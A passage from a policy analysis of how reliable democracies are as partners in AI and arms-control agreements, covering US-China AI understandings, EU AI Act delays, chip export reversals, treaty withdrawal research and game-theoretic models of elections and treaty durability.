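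The United States also supported a separate series of summits on military AI. In September 2024 it endorsed the plan agreed at the second summit, in Seoul, but China did not. Neither country signed the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed it, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

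With its refusal, the United States stopped supporting an effort it had helped to lead, though this did not cancel the 2023 declaration. Geopolitechs quotes a Beijing Daily reporter, Jin Liang, who thought that the United States wanted to protect its lead in military AI and that China wanted room to catch up. Jin also suggested a reason that applied to both countries: military AI is so secret that neither could easily check whether the other was following the rules. These are a journalist's inferences, not official explanations, but the last one is plausible whichever party governs in Washington.

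American policy at the United Nations changed more sharply. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and passed without a vote. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, to appoint a scientific panel on AI.

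### Delays to the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious Western AI law, and the EU has revised it without any comparable change of leadership. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments supported a delay.

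Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission when it proposed the act and when it proposed the delay. The Commission justified the delay by arguing, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. European companies and the Trump administration had also been pressing for looser digital rules.

The delay left in place the duties most relevant to AI restraint, which since August 2025 have required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU could not have removed those duties as quickly as Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement, because amending the AI Act needs the agreement of the Parliament and a large majority of governments. Even for a postponement, that process gave companies and other countries months of warning.

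### Reversals on chip exports

The Biden administration began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Trump administration kept the basic system but repeatedly changed what it allowed. These rules show how far American AI policy has stayed steady, although they were restrictions on China rather than commitments to it.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped the chipmaker Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with Biden's limits. Nvidia put the cost at up to $5.5 billion. In May the administration abandoned a rule that Biden had issued a week before leaving office, which would have capped chip sales to most countries. In July it said it would allow H20 sales after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese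 customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip that Biden's rules had kept out of China, with the government taking 25%.

By November 2026 the administration was tightening the rules again. The Commerce Department moved to limit Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license, but that China had ordered few because it was building up its own chip industry.

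A change of president explains the end of Biden's last rule, but not the reversals on the H20, which all happened within five months under one president. A partner that watched only American elections would not have seen them coming. They also matter for any deal that offers China chips in exchange for AI restraint, since the president could stop the supply without asking Congress.

### What the United States and China have agreed

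The Trump administration negotiated with China while rejecting global governance. This was consistent, because it objected mainly to international bodies having authority over American AI. The United States and China have announced four understandings on AI since November 2024. All are political commitments, and no published account of them includes a way to check compliance.

| Meeting | Reported understanding | Who reported it |
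|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will start a dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry and Bessent |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue will cover risks and benefits, and a new channel will handle AI incidents | Both governments, in nearly identical words |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent; China's summary has only a general call for human control of AI |

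**Nuclear weapons.** Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump's election victory. Both governments' summaries said the two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI.

The statement covers the decision to launch but not the AI systems that might inform it, such as software that warns of an incoming attack. A president could keep formal control and still launch because of a computer's mistake. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has proposed more detailed rules for assessing and controlling these risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He thought it unrealistic to ban AI entirely from nuclear command and communications.

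Better sources on the May 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi in Beijing describe only an agreement to hold talks on AI, though some outlets reported that the two leaders signed an AI safety pact. *China-US launch AI dialogue* explains that China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue but did not define its scope. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no explicit mention of technology issues in either government's summary of the meeting, so the ministry may have announced the dialogue separately.

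Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks. By July the two governments were planning them for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They held the first session that month as part of their trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They had held an AI dialogue in May 2024, under Biden, but had not formally discussed AI risks between then and the Beijing summit.

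After the Washington summit in September, the American and Chinese governments said they had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in what they call the technology. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese statement still uses "AI", although the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

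The name matters little, but the statements also don't explain how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A channel could still be useful. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, has warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

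None of this requires either country to build less powerful AI or build it more slowly. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they placed on AI in global competition made aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump had told reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

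**Military decisions.** Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. His wording varied in the remarks AsiaOne quotes. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

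These would be very different rules. The first could require a person to approve every target an autonomous drone selects. The last would allow the drone to choose its own targets once a commander had started the operation. It would change little, because people normally make the decision to start a war.

China's official summary does not show which version Xi accepted, if any. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The summary records no agreement on military decisions. Xi had used similar language about human control in Washington in September. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

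Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but when only one side has described a promise in detail, it is hard to enforce it or even to accuse anyone of breaking it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned at the same meeting that regulation could hamper innovation.

### What survived the change of president

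Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement and last chip rule, and withdrew American support for AI governance at the UN. He kept the basic system of export controls and continued testing models for national security risks. The principle of human control also survived. Biden affirmed it for nuclear weapons, and two years later Trump's Treasury secretary called a broader version one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

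The principle probably survived because it required the United States to give up very little. Biden's 2022 nuclear policy had already required human involvement in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in December 2024 Congress endorsed the same idea in a defense law. American commanders don't want to hand the decision to a machine, and no large industry loses money if they keep it. Biden's reporting rule, by contrast, imposed duties on some of the country's most valuable companies, and Republicans had campaigned against it. A cap on training compute would be much more like the reporting rule, but far more expensive.

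The nuclear principle's survival is therefore little reason to expect a future president to keep a burdensome limit on AI. The failures are not conclusive either, because Trump revoked an order that Biden had issued alone and declined to sign texts that nobody was obliged to sign. No Western government has yet had to decide whether to stay in a ratified treaty that places the same limits on its own AI and a rival's.

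## How often democracies leave agreements, and what it costs them

The table compares the main exits by democracies described so far. Most governments had several reasons to leave, so the choice of main trigger is partly a matter of judgment.

| Exit | Legal form | Route out | Notice required | Main trigger | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Kyoto Protocol | Treaty | Never ratified | None | Failed bargain, then an election | No |
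| United States, test ban | Treaty | Never ratified | None | Senate opposition | Still unratified |
| United States, ABM Treaty | Treaty | Withdrawal | Six months | Changed threat and an election | No |
| United States, Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | Announced reversal | None | Election | No |
| United States, INF Treaty | Treaty | Withdrawal | Six months | Russia's breach and China's missiles | No |
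| United States, Open Skies | Treaty | Withdrawal | Six months | Russia's breach | No |
| United States, Paris (2020) | Executive agreement | Withdrawal | One year, after a three-year bar | Election | After 107 days |
| United States, Paris (2026) | Executive agreement | Withdrawal | One year | Election | None so far |
| United States, climate convention | Treaty | Withdrawal | One year | Election | Exit due in February 2027 |
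| France, NATO command | Treaty | Withdrawal | One year | Failed bargain and changed threat | After 43 years |
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | Treaty | Withdrawal | One year | Election and a missed target | No |
| Britain, European Union | Treaty | Withdrawal | Two years | Referendum promised before an election | No |
| Japan, whaling convention | Treaty | Withdrawal | About six months | Failed bargain | No |
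| European Union, Energy Charter Treaty | Treaty | Withdrawal | One year | Failed bargain | No |
| Five states, landmine convention | Treaty | Withdrawal | Six months | Changed threat | No |

An election alone was the main trigger in four cases, all after victories by Donald Trump. In the other cases, an election combined with something else or played little part. Researchers have counted exits across all countries to find out whether democracies leave more often than autocracies.

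### How rare withdrawal is

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) provides the longest count of withdrawals from international organizations. It records 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, with no increase in recent years. About half of the countries that left later returned to the same organization. Governments threaten to leave far more often than they leave, and they do not carry out roughly 90% of their threats.

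Many of these threats are bargaining tactics. In 2018, for example, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for delivering mail between countries. He won lower costs for the United States and canceled the exit before the waiting period ended.

These figures are less reassuring for arms control than they look. They cover only formal organizations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Of the exits in the table, only those of Britain and Japan clearly qualify. An organization with many members also continues after one leaves, so that country can seek to rejoin, whereas the ABM and INF treaties ended when the United States left.

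Rejoining an agreement can take a long time and may not last. The United States announced its exit from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 1983 and came back in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

Schmidt's counts from the UN's treaty register also show that exit is rare. Between 1945 and 2010, states recorded 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties but left a treaty that continued without them only 572 times, about once for every 130 ratifications.

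### Are democracies more likely to leave?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas reported in 2019 that withdrawals from international organizations since 1945 were linked mainly to geopolitics, especially to a country wanting different policies from the other members, and to a lesser extent to democracy. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) reused their data and counted only 188 withdrawals in more than 160,000 years of membership, or about one for every 850 years. That total counts each country's membership in each organization separately.

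The more democratic a state was, the more likely it was to leave. Taken at face value, the main estimate implies that a full democracy's odds of leaving in a given year are about three times those of an otherwise similar full autocracy, though the yearly risk is still well below 1%.

The gap between democracies and autocracies was largest in organizations with real authority over their members, such as those that can bind them by majority vote. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild argue that voters blame their government for decisions it had no power to block, while autocrats have less to fear from public anger. Britain left UNESCO in 1985 after most other members rejected its reform proposals.

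*Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period and reaches a different result. It examines exits from 1900 to 2023 in overlapping 11-year periods. States that had become more democratic were usually no more likely than others to leave organizations, except in the early 1900s, when they left more often.

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild compared democracies with autocracies, whereas Fairley and colleagues tested whether a country leaves more organizations in a year when its own level of democracy rises. The United States and Britain are among the countries that have left organizations most often, but their democracy scores barely change in most years. Their exits therefore have little influence on Fairley and colleagues' result, which is better evidence about new democracies than about established ones.

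The small number of withdrawals adds to the uncertainty. At three or four a year, an 11-year period contains only about 40, so it would be easy to miss a real difference between democracies and autocracies.

This does not explain everything, because Fairley and colleagues report that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2025 book also found no correlation between a country's level of democracy and withdrawal. The book may have found none because its data cover a longer period, including the late 1930s, when Germany, Italy, Japan and their partners were leaving the League of Nations and other bodies.

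Established democracies may therefore have left international organizations somewhat more often than autocracies since 1945, but the evidence is too weak to treat this as a general rule. None of these studies covers non-ratification or exits from most arms-control treaties, which matter more for a limit on AI.

### New leaders and old promises

If elections made democracies unreliable, we would expect more exits after a change of government. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found no significant increase when a government's orientation changed between left, center and right, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

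Research is divided on whether democracies make reliable military allies. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that they are less reliable, because shifting majorities and interest groups change what their governments want. They found that democracies were less likely than other states to fight for an ally at war. But in 2009, Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that autocracies became more likely to break their alliances when a new leader came to power with the support of different groups in society than the previous leader, while democracies did not.

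Both findings could be right. Fighting for an ally is an extremely heavy burden, and a government has to decide whether to take it on under the conditions at the time. Staying in an alliance during peacetime is usually a small burden, so a new democratic leader has less reason to leave. A strict limit on AI would fall in between, because the government would bear a noticeable burden every year, but without the emergency of a war.

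Coalition governments might reverse themselves less often, since one party can veto another's plan to leave. Weyrauch describes an opposing argument, that coalition partners make more extreme decisions because voters cannot tell which of them to blame. An American president needs no coalition partner's consent, which may help explain why the United States has reversed itself so quickly on the Paris Agreement.

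### What the members left behind do

A country that leaves a treaty may find it harder to make the next one. Schmidt tested this on 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a multilateral treaty that continued without it. Schmidt excluded later exits from the same treaty because one exit makes others more likely and governments may already have adjusted to the first.

Schmidt measured cooperation by counting how many of the leaver's existing treaties another country ratified each year. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so its score toward the United States that year was four.

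A country's score could fall for reasons unrelated to the exit, such as a general slowdown in treaty-making. Schmidt therefore matched each remaining member with countries outside the treaty that had joined treaties with the leaver and traded with it at similar rates over the previous four years, and that had similar power and levels of democracy. The estimated effect is the change among members minus the change among these outsiders. If members' ratifications fell by 10% and outsiders' by 2%, the estimate would be a fall of about 8%.

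In the seven years after a country left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties alongside it. The gap was 5.3% one year after the exit and peaked at 9.8% after four years. The average treaty in the sample had about 25 members. Without the exit, they would have made about 368 such ratifications in total over the seven years, so the exit led to about 29 fewer.

To check whether relations were already getting worse before the exit, Schmidt repeated the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier, and found no significant fall. The fall after actual exits was larger when the leaver was a major power. It persisted when the leaver changed its leader, so electing a new government doesn't seem to repair the damage by itself.

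Countries outside the treaty did not detectably change their behavior. If leaving gave a country a general reputation for breaking its word, we would expect outsiders to react too, because withdrawals are public. Schmidt concludes that governments react mainly to what they have experienced themselves. When France left NATO's command in 1966, its allies were angry, but the Soviet ambassador said his country would gladly sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France.

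China's complaints do not fit this theory well. China took part in the Iran deal and belongs to the Paris Agreement, so the American exits from those two should trouble it most. Yet in its 2025 white paper on arms control, China complained about the American exits from the ABM and INF treaties, which it was never party to. The white paper may be more propaganda than evidence of what Chinese officials expect. But a rival can also learn from an exit that hurts its security, even if it was not a party to the treaty.

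Other limits of the study also call for caution in applying the result to AI. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and the study left out bilateral treaties. It also measured how many treaties countries ratified, not how much they were willing to give up in them. A government could keep joining routine agreements alongside the United States while refusing to rely on it for anything important.

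### Costs beyond the treaty

Other research suggests that outsiders do react to withdrawal in some ways. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that leaving an international organization was associated with worse political-risk ratings, lower investor confidence and a lower chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. But it also found that leaving economic organizations usually had limited material costs.

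These findings may be compatible with Schmidt's. The remaining members also vote in Security Council elections, so they could account for some of the lost support. Countries often leave organizations during coups or other crises that would worry investors anyway, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of leaving.

These penalties are probably too small to stop a country as powerful as the United States from leaving an agreement when its president strongly wants to. The United States already has a permanent seat on the Security Council, and losing a few ratifications over seven years is unlikely to decide an election.

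The remaining members may worry more that others will follow. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's estimate implies that a member's odds of leaving rise about twentyfold in the year after the organization's largest economy leaves. The starting risk is so low that a typical member's chance of leaving is still only about 2%. Larger waves do happen, though, and after Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more democracies left by 2017.

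Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that most organizations survive when members withdraw, although the exit of founding members can hasten an organization's end. Surprisingly, organizations seemed more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left, often because they reformed or the member came back.

### Autocracies that leave and democracies that cheat

Autocracies have often left agreements openly. The Axis powers did so in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies left several global organizations between 1949 and 1952, including the World Health Organization and UNESCO.

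North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. It had already violated the treaty in secret, so it defected both secretly and openly. Russia openly abandoned START II, left the Open Skies Treaty and revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty. In 2023 it also withdrew from the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

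Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States, a regional bloc, in January 2025. The bloc had suspended all three after military coups, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe their departure as partly an effort to save face. The three governments had already formed their own alliance in 2023. Their exits show that autocracies can reverse their commitments after a change of leader. A coup is harder for partners to foresee than an election, which has a scheduled date.

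Democracies have also broken agreements in secret. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held and abused terrorism suspects at secret sites in Poland, Romania and Lithuania. The first of these sites opened in Poland in late 2002. American journalists revealed the network in November 2005, but governments kept denying their part in it for years. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland had violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and in 2018 it ruled the same for Romania and Lithuania.

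South Korea is an example closer to arms control. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier without reporting it to international inspectors. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. It disclosed the work after accepting stricter inspections, so verification probably helped expose the violation.

These cases partly support the common view, since a free press exposed the detention sites within about three years. By comparison, the Soviet Union kept lying about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years after American satellites found it. But three years could be far too long for an agreement on AI, which can change greatly in that time. A violation by a small group of officials or a single laboratory might also be easier to keep secret than a program involving several countries.

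Nobody can count undiscovered violations, so comparisons of how often democracies and autocracies cheat can be wrong. If each group committed ten secret violations, and outsiders discovered six of the democracies' but only three of the autocracies', democracies would appear to cheat twice as much. Autocracies could also appear to cheat more than they do, relative to democracies, because much of the public evidence about arms-control violations comes from the American government, which has more reason to search for and publicize violations by Russia or China than by itself or its allies.

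Data on withdrawals cannot show whether democracies cheat less in secret. Schmidt notes that the UN register does not show when a country stops complying without announcing that it has left. It would not show secret violations either. The belief that democracies cheat less in secret therefore rests on the argument that they find secrets harder to keep, supported by a small number of exposed cases.

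## How expected elections change what a rival will sign

A government negotiating with a democracy can anticipate the next election. It can ask for less, demand more, wait for the result or refuse altogether, so the chance of a reversal can shape an agreement long before anyone leaves it. Putnam's two-level game dealt with winning domestic approval for a new deal, and later models add an election after the signing. *The shadow of the polls* (Smith and Hayes, 1996), an early example, assumes that a deal lasts only as long as both sides support it, so negotiators sign with the next renegotiation in mind.

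### Friendly and hostile governments

Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Reelection and Renegotiation*, modeled a foreign government that wants a democracy to join a project, such as a climate agreement, and offers concessions in return. The democracy has two parties, one friendlier to the project than the other, but neither would take part without concessions. An election follows the initial negotiation, and then an unpredictable event, such as a recession, changes what the project is worth to the democracy. The election winner can then demand better terms. If the foreign government refuses, the winner must either keep the old terms or leave.

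Such a demand works only if the winner would rather leave than keep the old terms. Suppose the project is worth 10 to the foreign government, which has promised concessions worth 5. Taking part costs the friendly party 4 and the hostile party 7. The friendly party gains 1 from the existing deal, so nobody would believe its threat to leave. The hostile party loses 2, so it can credibly demand concessions worth up to 10. But if a recession adds 4 to both parties' costs, the hostile party's cost rises to 11, which is more than the project is worth to the foreign government, and the project ends. The friendly party's cost would be 8, so it could still reach a new deal. Voters must choose between a party that may get larger concessions and a party less likely to lose the deal.

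If voters ignore the deal when they vote, the chance of a new government has no effect on whether the two governments sign. They sign whenever the project is worth more to them jointly than it costs. The project's value after the election depends on who wins and what happens, and the terms agreed before the election affect only how the two sides divide that value.

This result assumes that when the democracy leaves, its partner stops gaining from the project but suffers no further loss. That assumption often fails in arms control. Iran, for example, suffered a further loss when the United States left the nuclear deal, because some of its concessions were hard to reverse. Buisseret and Bernhardt acknowledge that the conditions for signing can change if the project has start-up costs.

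Elections also matter more if the deal affects how people vote. A generous deal gives voters something to protect, which helps the friendly party. With a poor deal or none, they have more to gain from a tough negotiator, which helps the hostile party. Shortly before an election, a friendly government and its foreign partner may therefore sign a deal that would otherwise not be worth signing, because both want the friendly party to win. A hostile government facing an election may refuse a beneficial deal because signing would weaken the case for re-electing it.

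As supporting evidence, Buisseret and Bernhardt cite Stephanie Rickard and Teri Caraway's finding that the International Monetary Fund demanded milder labor-market reforms for loans negotiated within six months of an election. But voters may care much less about an arms or climate agreement than about their jobs. Obama concluded the Iran deal 16 months before the 2016 election and the Paris Agreement 11 months before it, and his party still lost the presidency.

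The model also qualifies the Schelling conjecture, the idea that a negotiator with tough opponents at home gets better terms. This can hold when the opponents have a veto over ratification, as a third of the Senate does. If they must first win an election, a more extreme opposition may lead the foreign government to offer less, because voters are less likely to elect that opposition.

### Whether to demand more, settle or wait

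*International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) models a foreign power that can ask a democracy for large concessions, ask for moderate ones, or wait until after the election. A dovish leader would accept either demand on its merits, while a hawkish leader would accept only the moderate one. The deal in place before the election affects what each possible winner does afterward.

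| Deal before the election | If the dove wins | If the hawk wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | Large concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Moderate concessions | The deal continues | The deal continues |
| Large concessions | The deal continues | The hawk renegotiates and concedes nothing |

Suppose a dove is in office, each side has an even chance of winning, and the next term lasts four years. With Melnick and Smith's illustrative payoffs, and if every year counts equally, the foreign power should demand large concessions when the election is more than about 16 months away, because it has time to benefit before a hawk can undo the deal. Between 16 and five months before the election, it should settle for moderate concessions, which either winner would keep. With less than five months left, it should wait. The exact months depend on the payoffs, but the example shows how an approaching election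 can first make a deal more moderate and durable, and then delay it.

Voters who look ahead also affect how leaders behave. A dove may reject large concessions because only the hawk could renegotiate them, which would give the hawk an advantage in the election. A hawk in office may reject even a moderate deal that benefits both countries, because settling the issue would remove the hawk's electoral advantage.

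Melnick and Smith use the Iran deal as an example, arguing that Trump's willingness to leave gave him more leverage. But in their model, the foreign power always gives in to a credible threat to leave, because it prefers any deal to none. Iran did not give in, and the deal collapsed. The model is better at explaining why a new president would reopen a deal than what happens if the other side refuses. They also treat the foreign power as a single actor, although they note that the American withdrawal helped hardliners win elections in Iran.

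### Treaties that only one party would keep

Governments sometimes have an electoral reason to sign agreements that their opponents will abandon. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, modeled a treaty that requires a country to cut pollution and sets a sanction for failing to. Suppose complying costs a green party 4 and a brown party 8. A sanction of 9 would make both parties comply, and Battaglini and Harstad call such a treaty strong. A sanction of 3 would make neither comply. A sanction between 4 and 8 would make only the green party comply, and they call such a treaty weak.

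A weak treaty can help either party win. If the sanction is 7, the typical voter would rather comply and has a reason to elect the green party. If it is 5, that voter would rather accept the sanction and has a reason to elect the brown party. A strong treaty gives neither party this advantage, since both would comply. A government that cares enough about staying in office will therefore choose a weak treaty, even if a strong treaty or no treaty would be better for the country. It will also promise larger cuts than it otherwise would, partly to make up for the chance that its successor won't deliver them.

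Battaglini and Harstad see Kyoto as an example, because Gore accepted an ambitious target that the United States was likely to ratify only if he became president. Their account relies partly on interviews by Hovi and colleagues, so it does not independently support the view that Clinton and Gore mainly wanted to look climate-friendly. Australia also fits the model, since a conservative government signed the protocol and a Labor government ratified it nine years later. Japan fits less well, because it ratified the protocol and met its target by buying credits.

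Battaglini and Harstad's statistical evidence is mixed. Among 151 countries and 31 environmental treaties, democracies were more likely to sign within five years. Their model also implies that treaties should reduce emissions less in democracies. A simple comparison of carbon dioxide emissions suggested the opposite, and the predicted pattern appeared only when they controlled for fixed differences between countries.

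Spycher (2024), in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, used a model to show that a green government often has to weaken a treaty to make it acceptable to a brown successor, one that cares less about the environment, especially when the parties are far apart. A brown government has less need to compromise, because a green successor would usually ratify whatever it had negotiated. If the model is right, a rival should pay less attention to how much a government promises than to whether the opposition would keep the promise. The same pattern in arms control would mean that the most durable deals come from the party more skeptical of restraint, but that these deals are modest.

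### The turnover trap

A new leader can raise the risk of war even without abandoning any agreement. In Wolford's *The Turnover Trap* (2007), leaders differ in their resolve, meaning their willingness to fight rather than back down, and rivals cannot observe it directly. A new leader therefore has a reason to act tough, to build a reputation that deters later challenges. A rival also has a reason to push a new leader, who may turn out to be weak. Amanda Licht, who later worked with Wolford on the theory, told Binghamton University that neither leader wants a war, but that the rival is tempted enough by possible concessions to risk one.

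In *Same as the Old Boss?*, Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021) argued that the trap occurs only when a rival is unsure of the new leader's resolve and expects to deal with that leader again. Among democracies, they expected it mainly when the new leader had no connection to the predecessor's supporters, as when the opposition wins an election. According to Binghamton University, the study found that domestic politics and how the leader came to power have a good deal of influence on when the trap occurs.

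This research is about military crises rather than treaties, but it suggests that a change of party may lead a rival to test an agreement by demanding new terms or cheating a little, and may lead the new government to respond harshly. A new president might even leave an agreement partly to look tough, though that goes beyond the theory.

Elections can also make leaders more reliable. In *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, Conconi and Sahuguet modeled repeated dealings and found that full cooperation can last only if leaders can seek re-election. A leader who must soon leave office has less to lose from cheating. By that logic, an American president is a riskier partner in a second term than in a first.

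*The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* examines another way elections could help, which is that voters have a reason to remove a leader who cheated if partners refuse to cooperate with that leader but forgive the country once the leader is gone. Schmidt's data cast some doubt on whether partners forgive this readily. After a country left a treaty, the other members continued to ratify fewer treaties alongside that country even when it had changed its leader.

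### How long a deal might last

A simple example shows how much elections might matter to a rival. Suppose a democracy holds elections every four years, each election has a 50% chance of changing the party in power, and a new party has a 60% chance of leaving the deal. The chance of exit at each election is then 30%, so the deal has a 70% chance of surviving one election, 49% of surviving two and 34% of surviving three.

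If the two sides sign at the start of a term, the deal lasts 4 ÷ 0.3 = 13.3 years on average. If they sign a year before an election, the deal is safe for that year and has a 0.7 chance of surviving the election. If it survives, it lasts another 13.3 years on average, so the overall average is 1 + 0.7 × 13.3 = 10.3 years. A few very long-lived deals raise these averages. Even the deal signed at the start of a term has a 51% chance of ending within eight years.

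Governments may already have reasons to ratify agreements early in a term. Cazals and Sauquet (2013), in *When does cooperation win and why?*, studied 48 global environmental agreements from 1976 to 1999 and found that elections affected when countries ratified. They argued that leaders delay costly commitments until after an election, when voters and industry have less power to punish them. Leaders of developing countries may instead ratify before an election if doing so brings aid or other benefits.

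The example probably overstates the chance of exit, because it gives every party that takes over the same 0.6 chance of leaving, even the party that signed the deal. If the signing party always kept the deal on returning to power, the average life of a deal signed at the start of a term would rise from 13.3 to 18.7 years.

### Whether a rival should sign

Suppose the rival gains 1 unit for each year the deal lasts and loses L units when the democracy leaves, perhaps because the rival has given up a technological lead. Its expected net gain is 13.3 − L if it signs at the start of a term and 10.3 − L if it signs a year before an election. If refusing means never getting a deal, the rival should sign at the start of a term if L is below 13.3, and a year before an election if L is below 10.3.

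With a year to go, however, the rival could wait for the result. Suppose any new government that would keep the deal would also sign it. The rival then has a 0.7 chance of getting the deal after the election, so waiting is worth 0.7 × (13.3 − L). Signing now adds one year's gain but also a 0.3 chance of losing L, so the rival should sign now only if L is below 3.3. A rival with an L of 6 would wait, even though signing now would be profitable on average.

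The same rival should sign now if the opposition might keep an existing deal but would never agree to a new one. Waiting then works only if the present government wins, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (13.3 − L), assuming the rival gets no later chance. Signing now is better whenever L is below 7.3. The prospect of a harder-line successor gives the rival a reason to sign now if that successor would find it easier to keep an agreement than to make one.

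If L is above 13.3, the rival should refuse to sign at any point in the term, even if it would sign with a government that could never lose power. Iran demanded a guarantee to try to reduce the risk that a later government would withdraw.

These calculations give distant years the same weight as near ones. A rival that discounts the future by 10% a year could accept an L of up to 15.5 at the start of a term, because the gains come first and the loss comes later. A year before an election, its limit would fall from 10.3 to 9.1, because the loss might come soon. The example also ignores risk aversion. A government that thinks an exit could threaten its survival may refuse a deal that looks profitable on average.

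### Secret breaches and open exits

A rival also needs to know how long it would be at a disadvantage if the other side stopped complying. If inspectors have a 20% chance of detecting a secret breach each year, the breach goes undetected for an average of 5 years (1 ÷ 0.2), and about a third of such breaches last longer than that. If the other side instead withdraws openly with 12 months' notice, a rival that needs 18 months to respond is at a disadvantage for only six months. The disadvantage from open withdrawal is longer only if the rival's response time, minus the notice period, exceeds the average time to detection.

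| Yearly chance of detection | Average secret breach | Notice period | Partner's response time | Exposure after open exit | Longer exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 months | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months | Secret breach |
| 20% | 60 months | None | 18 months | 18 months | Secret breach |
| 80% | 15 months | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months | Secret breach |
| 80% | 15 months | None | 18 months | 18 months | Open exit |
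| 20% | 60 months | 12 months | 84 months | 72 months | Open exit |

Open exit is therefore worse when inspections are good and notice is short, or when the partner needs many years to catch up.

The table assumes that a cheater stops when caught, as the Soviet Union eventually did at Krasnoyarsk. If the cheater continues, as Russia did with the 9M729 missile, the partner also remains exposed for the full time it needs to respond after discovering the breach. With the numbers in the top row, exposure would then last 60 + 18 = 78 months. A single open exit could never expose the partner for longer than such a breach, whatever the notice period.

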